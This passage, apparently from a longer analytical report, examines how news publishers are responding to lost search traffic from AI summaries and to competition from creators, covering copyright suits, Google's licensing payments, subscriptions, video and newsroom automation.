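Publishers have also sued technology companies, mainly over copyright and market power. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. The companies argue that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Penske has sued Google, alleging that it uses its market power to force publishers to supply material for AI answers, because publishers that block Google would lose their place in search.

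Penske's case matters more for search traffic because a win could let publishers appear in search results without having to accept summaries of their articles, as they do now. A win for the *Times* could make AI companies pay for past articles, but it wouldn't necessarily stop Google from summarising new ones.

The largest known settlement so far went to book authors. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over roughly half a million works. The settlement is limited evidence of what news is worth, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and Anthropic was settling over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A newspaper whose articles were openly available on its own site would have to make a different case.

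Litigation is also expensive. The *Times* spent $10.8 million on its AI case in 2024, about half of what Amazon reportedly pays it each year. A local newspaper could not afford that, so it depends on larger companies to win a ruling that helps everyone. If a large publisher settles instead, it gets paid but sets no precedent that local papers can use.

### Google's payments and collective licences

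Google started to pay some publishers while these cases were under way. In June 2026 it accepted that publishers needed a "new value exchange", according to Brooker's *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (2026). Keys's *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search* (2026) reported that by September Google was paying nearly 100 publishers in a trial. In October Google acknowledged the payments and expanded the programme, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

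Google's payments depend on how much a publisher's work contributes to answers in search and other products, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. This sounds fairer than a flat fee, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a contribution. In the public inquiry example, one newspaper may have found the former minister's email, another may have explained it most clearly, and a third may merely have published the page that Google's system retrieved. If Google paid the third, it would reward being easy to find over doing the reporting. Publishers can't check the calculation without data that only Google has. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that some critics were sceptical of the scheme.

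Google is piloting AI-written overviews of articles in Google News and the Gemini chatbot. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026), Google asked participating publishers to give it broad rights to their content, including for AI training, or lose their fees. A publisher that needs money this year might accept a modest payment for rights that would be worth more if publishers won in court.

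Still, the payments weaken the argument that Google will never pay. Google now has a working method for valuing publishers' contributions, so regulators could ask it to extend the scheme to all publishers. But the scheme covers only about 100 publishers, and the News Media Association's members alone publish about 900 titles in Britain.

Collective licensing is meant to help the publishers left out. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc., lets website owners add licensing terms that software can read to their robots.txt files. They can ask for a fee each time a crawler takes a page or each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. An associated organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for many sites at once, much as music rights societies collect royalties for songwriters.

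That would spare a small newspaper the cost of negotiating, and a large enough group would be harder to replace than any single member. But the file only states terms, and a crawler can ignore it. Music societies can collect from a bar because copyright law clearly requires the bar to have a licence, whereas the law on AI is still in dispute. A network company such as Cloudflare can block crawlers that don't pay, but a publisher that blocked Google's search crawler would disappear from Google's search results. Whether RSL works with Google therefore depends heavily on which opt-outs regulators enforce. Some respondents to the CMA similarly said that finer controls would help content markets develop.

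### Whether readers will pay instead

A publisher that can't get enough money from AI companies could ask its readers for more. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of people paid for online news in 2026 across 20 richer markets where paywalls are common, down from 18% in 2025. Norway (40%) and Sweden (32%) are far ahead, but most markets seem unable to get above 20%. In the United States, the share fell four percentage points in a year.

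Among people who pay for online news, 56% pay a traditional news organisation, such as a newspaper or broadcaster, and others pay online-only outlets, news aggregators or individual writers. About one person in ten across the 20 markets therefore pays a traditional news organisation.

The Institute links the lack of growth partly to the shrinking audience for publishers' own sites, which leaves fewer people to turn into subscribers. Falling search traffic can't be the whole explanation, because the share of people who pay for news was already flat in most countries before that traffic fell sharply. Some people don't pay because they already get enough news for free.

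Publishers can also charge existing subscribers more. USA Today Co., which owns *USA Today* and many American local papers, lost 30% of its subscribers during 2025, while revenue per subscriber rose 27%, partly because it stopped discounting heavily. Together, these figures imply that subscription revenue fell by about 11% (0.70 × 1.27 = 0.89). The company may have sensibly shed subscribers who paid almost nothing, but the price increases did not make up for losing them.

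Raising subscription prices replaces more income if few subscribers cancel. If the invented publisher had 50,000 subscribers paying £5 a month, it could replace its £64,500 of lost advertising income by charging £6.29. If a tenth of them cancelled, it would have to charge the rest £6.99, a rise of 40%. It could probably do this once, but repeating it each time search traffic fell would be risky.

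*The New York Times* has avoided the problem by selling more than news. The share of its subscribers who paid only for news fell from 17% to 12% during 2025, and most now pay for a bundle that includes puzzles and cooking. AI summaries threaten crosswords less than news reports, because a summary of a crossword is no use to readers. Recipes are easier to replace, though subscribers may value having a large tested collection in one place. Few publishers could afford to build or buy such products, and a regional newspaper that added a crossword would have to compete with the *Times*.

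Smaller publishers have grown by offering something specific. The French investigative site Mediapart has almost 250,000 subscribers. Dennik N in Slovakia and Telegram in Croatia have also succeeded with subscriptions. The Mill Media has about 13,000 paying subscribers for local news in six British cities, or just over 2,000 per city. That can support a small newsroom but not the staff that a city newspaper once employed.

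People most often pay for news because it gives them useful content they can't get elsewhere. Radcliffe (2026), in *What the Digital News Report means for your media strategy*, quotes Egan calling this "the bedrock of a reader revenue strategy". Social motives, such as supporting journalism's role in society, also matter and are mentioned by 46% of payers, but the share varies a great deal by country. Among Canadians who pay, 63% give at least one social reason, nearly twice the share in Finland, yet Finns are about twice as likely to pay for news. An appeal to save journalism may therefore help an outlet with a clear mission, but the outlet still needs to offer something people want to read.

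### Creators' share of readers' and advertisers' money

Among people who pay for online news, 21% in the United States and 29% in Canada now pay a writer or other individual, according to the Reuters Institute. Most of this money goes to newsletter writers on services such as Substack, rather than to video creators, who earn mainly from advertising and sponsors.

The most successful newsletters can be large businesses. Heather Cox Richardson, a historian who writes about American politics, has more than 2.5 million Substack subscribers. Such totals usually include many free readers. If 5% of them paid $50 a year, the newsletter would earn $6.25 million, enough to employ about 60 reporters at $100,000 each. A historian writing commentary doesn't need 60 reporters, so readers' money can support popular writing about the news without paying for much newsgathering.

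It isn't clear how much of this money would otherwise have gone to newspapers. Survey respondents could name more than one kind of payment, so someone who pays for a newsletter may also subscribe to a newspaper. In Britain, people who pay for news are more likely than others to get some of it from creators, which suggests that many payers like both. But two newsletters at $5 a month each can cost as much as a newspaper subscription, and a household that wants to save money may cancel whichever it feels less attached to.

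Creators get far more money from advertisers than from readers. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for digital advertising, estimated that advertisers in the United States would spend $37 billion on creators in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The Pew Research Center estimated American newspapers' advertising revenue at a little under $10 billion in 2022. The expected increase in spending on creators in 2025 alone, between $7 billion and $8 billion, equals more than three-quarters of that.

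Most of this money probably did not come from newspapers. Brands may have taken much of it from television or other online advertising. The $37 billion covers creators of every kind, including people who review make-up or play video games, and news creators receive an unknown but presumably small share. The estimate comes from an organisation whose members sell digital advertising.

Newspapers can lose advertising even to creators who never mention the news. Suppose a furniture shop moves £2,000 a month of advertising from the invented publisher's site to a local video maker who reviews sofas. At £10 per thousand pages, that is as much as the publisher earns from about 133,000 search visits, though none of its readers has left. If enough advertisers do the same, the publisher may also have to lower its prices. After it lost 43% of its search traffic, visitors from search would still view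 8.55 million pages a month. Cutting the price of advertising on those pages from £10 to £9 per thousand would cost the publisher another £8,550 a month, more than it would lose by withdrawing from Google's AI answers.

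## Whether the answer to one threat worsens the other

A publisher that is losing income can't respond to AI and to creators separately, because both responses use the same budget and staff. Some work that protects a newsroom from AI summaries also makes it compete more directly with creators, and some ways of competing with creators make it more dependent on Google.

### What executives favour

In *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, Newman reports asking executives what would be more or less important for newsrooms to focus on if journalism is to compete with AI. The 264 who answered favoured work that a short summary can't easily replace.

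| Focus | Net score |
|---|---|
| Original reporting | +91 |
| Analysis and explanation | +82 |
| Video | +79 |
| General news | –38 |
| Service journalism | –42 |

Original reporting scored +91, so fewer than 5% of respondents can have said it would matter less. Opinion on service journalism, which scored –42, may have been more divided, since up to 29% could have said it would matter more. The question was about newsrooms in general, so the answers are closer to advice for the industry than to spending plans for respondents' own newsrooms.

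Newman also asked executives what they would do about creators. Some 76% wanted their journalists to act more like creators, while 50% planned to work with creators, 31% to hire them and 28% to form joint ventures. These figures add up to 185%, so many executives must have chosen more than one option.

### Moving from text to video

Video offers some protection from AI summaries. In the public inquiry example, an AI answer can report that the former minister denied seeing the warning, but a video also shows the long pause before the denial. However, software can still transcribe the speech and summarise it. YouTube was already the most visible source in AI Overviews when DMG Media checked in 2025. Anyone who follows such a link arrives at YouTube rather than the newspaper's own site.

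Making videos also puts a newspaper in competition with creators in the feeds where they are strongest, and if most publishers make more of them, they will compete with one another there too. Suppose the invented publisher that lost £64,500 a month in search advertising tried to earn it back on YouTube. If it kept £2 per thousand views, it would need about 32 million views a month. The *Washington Post*'s main channel got 20.7 million in January 2026, from 139 videos. Sponsorship would reduce the number of views needed, but the publisher would also have to pay to make the videos.

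Google owns YouTube, so a publisher that moves into video to escape Google's summaries still depends on Google. According to the Reuters Institute, Piers North, chief executive of the publisher Reach, told investors that visits from Google Discover fell 46% in the second half of 2025 as the feed favoured video and material made by users. Making more video may be a sensible response, but it gives Google more influence over Reach's audience.

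Much of this problem would be avoided if people watched on publishers' own sites, but the share who watch news video there each week fell ten points from 2021, to 23%. The Swiss news site Watson has added a "flow mode", a feed much like TikTok's, to hold younger users' attention. It's a reasonable experiment, though Watson has to fill its feed with its own journalism, while TikTok can draw on everyone who posts there.

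Live video may suit broadcasters better than short clips. About a fifth of people who get news on YouTube watch live news there, and a broadcaster with a camera crew outside the inquiry can show what a creator at home can't. But creators' companies such as Kanał Zero also broadcast live, and Luzu TV, an Argentine channel that began on YouTube, has more than 3 million subscribers.

### Making journalists better known

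Creators have shown publishers that people become attached to a face and a voice. Walsh (2026) argues in *Evergreen Content Is Over*, an opinion piece for search marketers, that audiences now place their trust in people and that strategies for AI search should change accordingly.

There is some evidence that AI also favours individual reporters. In *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*, Pachal (2026) reports that public relations teams now track how often AI systems cite each journalist, and that the scores favour reporters who cover one subject in depth over big-name outlets. This gives specialists more influence, which can also benefit their employers. But a reporter with a high score has a stronger case for a pay rise or for leaving.

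Suppose a newspaper pays a columnist £60,000 a year, and 2,000 readers would pay £5 a month for the columnist's own newsletter. The newsletter would bring in £120,000 a year before tax and fees. If the newspaper's promotion doubles the number of readers willing to pay, it also doubles what the columnist could earn elsewhere. Jorgenson's move from the *Post* shows that this can happen with video too.

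Investigative reporters are harder to tempt away. A newspaper's lawyers check the story about the former minister's email and defend it if the minister sues, and the newspaper pays the reporter a salary during months with nothing ready to publish. Publishers therefore risk less by promoting investigators than by promoting commentators. That fits the executives' enthusiasm for original reporting, but commentators were the creators people mentioned most in the Institute's mapping.

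A publisher could also spread attention across several presenters, so that losing one matters less. Viewers might then feel less attached to any of them, which would defeat part of the purpose.

### Newsrooms' creator projects

Publishers have tried several ways of sharing in creators' success, which differ mainly in who employs the presenter and who would keep the audience if the publisher and presenter parted.

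| Project | Arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Wired* | Its writers present their own stories on video | Writers can build a following and leave |
| CNN Creators | CNN staff make videos for social platforms | Depends on other companies' feeds |
| DMG New Media | The *Daily Mail*'s owner develops creator-led channels | Needs presenters who will stay |
| *The Independent* and Adam Clery | A football channel on YouTube built around Clery | Worth little without Clery |
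| Vox Media | Works with well-known podcast hosts and sells advertising on their shows | Hosts can move when a contract ends |
| Ripple | A *Washington Post* plan to carry opinion pieces by outside writers | Adds to a plentiful supply of opinion |

By June 2026, the Reuters Institute was describing "creator labs" at the *Mail*, *The Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the Nordic publisher Schibsted. The idea had spread, but it is unclear whether it makes money, because profit figures for the projects in the table are hard to find. There also seem to be no public audience figures for Ripple. The *Post*'s layoffs in early 2026 left less money for experiments.

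*Wired*'s owner, Condé Nast, has another reason to continue with writer-led video. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* reported that the company had asked teams to plan for a future with no search traffic. A company planning for that has to find readers elsewhere, even in places it doesn't control.

The Athletic, a sports site owned by The New York Times Company, has reported 50 million views from videos by sports creators, according to Digiday. At the £2 per thousand in the earlier example, those views would be worth £100,000, enough to pay two reporters for a year. They could be worth much more if some viewers went on to subscribe, but view counts don't measure subscriptions.

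In October 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS, paid an estimated $150 million for The Free Press, an opinion and news company that Bari Weiss had built on Substack after leaving *The New York Times*. The Free Press had about 170,000 paying subscribers, so the price came to nearly $900 for each, though Paramount was also paying for Weiss, whom it made editor-in-chief of CBS News. An established company can evidently buy a creator's audience, but few newspapers could pay that much.

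The Reuters Institute expects such deals to blur the line between news organisations and creators, especially as publishers increasingly try to sound like individuals. A creator may become a supplier instead of a rival for a publisher that can form a lasting partnership, though the publisher will have to keep renewing the contract.

### Cutting the news that brings people in

Executives would cut general news and service journalism, but these bring in advertising income and future subscribers. The invented publisher had 5.7 million monthly search visits left after its 43% loss. Suppose 30% of them, or 1.71 million, go to general news and how-to articles produced by five reporters. At 1.5 pages per visit and £10 per thousand pages, those visits earn £25,650 a month in advertising. The reporters cost about £20,800 a month, so the publisher would lose money by cutting them even if none of the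 visitors subscribed.

If another 40% of those visits disappeared, advertising would bring in only £15,390, and cutting the five jobs would save money unless enough visitors became subscribers. A publisher risks losing useful income if it cuts too early and paying for work that few people see if it waits too long. The decision also depends on whether the five reporters move to original reporting or leave the company.

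Some large publishers still use basic information to attract people. During the 2026 World Cup, *USA Today* published updates on how to watch even the games its team had expected to interest few readers. Digiday's *The new World Cup SEO playbook* reported that the team found more interest than expected and less competition from other outlets. If rivals give up service journalism because of AI, publishers that keep doing it may gain some of the remaining visits. But a World Cup creates unusual demand, and an article on changing a tyre may not benefit in the same way.

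Jane Spencer, deputy editor of *The Guardian*'s American edition, told Digiday that it was adopting several strategies to keep casual readers of its World Cup coverage coming back after the tournament, whatever happened to search. The newspaper doesn't put its news behind a paywall and asks readers for voluntary support, so it needs a steady supply of people who might return.

*The New York Times* also lets newcomers read some articles before it asks them to pay. *Why The New York Times Puts Free Content First* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) notes that the newspaper gives free content some of the best space on its homepage, and recommends that other publishers do the same. Free articles give non-subscribers a reason to return, but a homepage can only do this for people who have already reached it.

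Executives have a reasonable defence for cutting general news. The keen news readers who remain are about as willing to pay as before, according to the Reuters Institute, and a publisher that wants only these readers can do without many casual visitors. But it still needs to replace subscribers who cancel or die, and young people who mainly get news from social platforms may never come across its site.

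### Personality and impartial news

The Reuters Institute found that 45% of people still prefer news that doesn't take sides, compared with 20% who prefer news that shares their point of view. It also found that 46% thought impartial news was best for other people.

The share of people who preferred news without a particular point of view fell only slightly over six years, from 51% to 48%. This comparison presumably covers fewer markets, which would explain why 48% differs from the overall figure of 45%. Preference for news that shares one's own view fell by four points, partly because more people answered "don't know".

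This is a problem for publishers that hope to copy the most opinionated creators. In the United States and Britain, people on both the left and the right are somewhat more likely than others to want news that shares their views, so a magazine with a political readership might gain from taking sides more clearly. But a broadcaster that needs viewers across the political spectrum could lose more people than it gained by doing the same.

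People may not watch what they say they want, and someone who agrees with a commentator may think the commentator is being fair. The 45% figure therefore doesn't guarantee an audience for a sober bulletin, though it suggests that a publisher known for impartiality has something to lose.

Journalists can act more like creators without becoming commentators. A reporter covering an inquiry into a minister could film the queue outside, read an important email aloud and explain what nobody knows yet, without giving an opinion on how the minister should be punished. This keeps much of the personal appeal and puts the publisher's reputation at less risk.

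The difficulty is greater when the personality is already known for strong opinions. In December 2025, two months after joining CBS News, Weiss held back a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador shortly before it was due to air. Weiss said it needed more reporting, while the correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, called the decision political. The programme broadcast the report the following month. Whoever was right, some viewers will find it harder to accept such a decision as neutral from an editor who became famous for commentary.

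### The squeezed middle

Newman forecast in January that distinctive human journalism and cheap automated output would both survive, while publishers in between would struggle. The argument depends on costs. In the invented newsroom, a reporter costs about £30 an hour. If the reporter spends an hour rewriting a press release and the article earns £10 from 1,000 views, it loses £20. If software writes the draft and the reporter spends five minutes checking it, the reporter's time costs about £2.50 and the article makes £7.50 before the cost of the software.

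If an exclusive about the former minister's email takes a reporter a month, it costs more than £4,000. Covering that through advertising alone would take over 400,000 page views, but 70 new subscribers at £5 a month would bring in £4,200 over a year. The hardest article to fund is a competent one, written entirely by a person, that says much the same as ten others, because it costs more than the automated version and gives nobody a reason to subscribe.

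Newsquest, one of Britain's largest local news companies, does ordinary reporting but also has AI-assisted reporters, who use software to draft articles from press releases and similar material and then check the results. Velora Cycling, which covers a single sport, relies more heavily on AI and can publish far more than a small staff could write unaided. Automation could support distinctive work at Newsquest if the company uses the hours saved to cover court hearings and carry out investigations, but local readers gain little if it only publishes more press releases or employs fewer people.

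Producing articles cheaply doesn't solve the problem of AI answers. If Newsquest's software can write an article from a press release, a chatbot can answer questions from the same release, and the reader doesn't need the article. Automated copy also lacks the personality that draws people to creators. Automation works best where the information is useful, few others publish it and each article needs only a small audience to pay for itself.

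Traffic data don't yet show a squeezed middle. In Chartbeat figures reported by Axios, the smallest publishers had lost a larger share of their search referrals than medium-sized ones. But size isn't a good measure of distinctiveness, because a site with 2,000 readers a day may be the only one covering its town. The Reuters Institute names *Le Monde*, News Corp Australia and Canada's *Globe and Mail* among companies whose reader revenue is still growing. Their growth is better evidence that some large publishers can do well with human journalism. It is weaker evidence about middle-ranking titles trying to become distinctive with fewer staff.

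### How Axios, The Guardian and The Athletic are adapting

In October 2026, the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO* (search engine optimisation, or work to make pages rank higher in search results) collected advice from experts at Axios, *The Guardian* and The Athletic. They argued that when many searches end without a click, building brand authority, a reputation that makes people seek out a particular outlet, matters more than chasing traffic.

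Axios has tried to make its work easy for AI systems to use. In an interview in *LLM citation mastery* (Brooker, 2026), its publisher, Nicholas Johnston, recommends the company's "Smart Brevity" style, which relies on short sentences and bullet points, as the best way to appear in AI answers. This may well get Axios more citations, but an article that fits into a few bullet points gives readers less reason to click than a long one. Axios therefore needs to make money from citations some other way, such as by bringing people to its newsletters and events.

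In *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, VandeHei (2026), who runs Axios, wrote that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios's. That overstates the loss for publishers as a whole, which still got more than half as many visits from Google search as a year earlier. Buttle expects Google to remain an important source of visits for years, and a publisher that neglected search now could lose those visits sooner than necessary.

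Other publishers are making less dramatic changes. Executives at Axios, Forbes, Consumer Reports and Hearst told Patterson (2026) that they were building on their existing search work instead of replacing it, using clearly structured pages and original reporting. *The New York Times* has put Christine Liang, who led its technical search work for seven years, in charge of AI and off-platform discovery. Her stated aim is to reach "readers — and agents — wherever they are", according to Digiday. An AI agent that reads an article doesn't see an advertisement or renew a subscription, so the *Times* will need either to be paid for that use or to find a way to reach the person the agent works for.

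An unnamed head of search at another publisher told Digiday about a different way to make money from AI visibility, which is to sell publishers' expertise to advertisers that want AI systems to mention them more often. The executive called this "such a serious moneymaker", but accepted that it wouldn't replace search traffic. Selling this expertise could also make AI answers more commercial, and a newspaper that helped a company appear in them would have to keep that work clearly separate from its reporting on the company.

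The Athletic has a more promising way to keep readers on its own site. Its homepage shows comment counts beside stories, which directs people to the liveliest discussions. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *How The Athletic Gets More Clicks With One Simple Trick*, thinks more publishers should try it. Supporters' arguments about a manager's tactics are hard to replace with a summary, and they don't depend on one famous writer staying. But sports fans may be unusually keen to argue, and comments under a report on immigration would cost far more to moderate.

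### Results that would show the remedies work

Publishers often report views, followers and articles published because those figures are easy to collect, but none of them shows whether a newsroom has replaced lost income or built an audience it can keep.

| Remedy | Result that would show it works | Figure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Original reporting | Exclusive stories bring in enough subscribers to cover their cost | Citations in AI answers |
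| Video | Viewers subscribe, or advertising and sponsorship cover production | Total views |
| Better-known journalists | Most of the audience stays after one leaves | Followers on personal accounts |
| Less general news | New subscriptions hold up a year later | Immediate savings |
| Automation | Reporters produce more original stories than before | Number of articles published |

Traffic still matters, but publishers need a fair baseline to compare it against. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that visits to top news sites in the United States fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Because November 2024 included a presidential election, comparing August 2026 with August 2027 would be a better test. Even then, a publisher that has chosen a smaller, more loyal audience could lose visits while its income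 grows.

Large local publishers could test some of these remedies. A company with 100 similar local titles could choose 50 at random, move some of their reporters from general news to investigations, and leave the other 50 unchanged. After two years, it could compare subscriptions, advertising income and the number of people who visit each site directly. It could test presenters in the same way by having a named reporter front the videos in half of its towns. The effect of those reporters leaving would be hardest to measure, because the company would have to wait for some of them to go.
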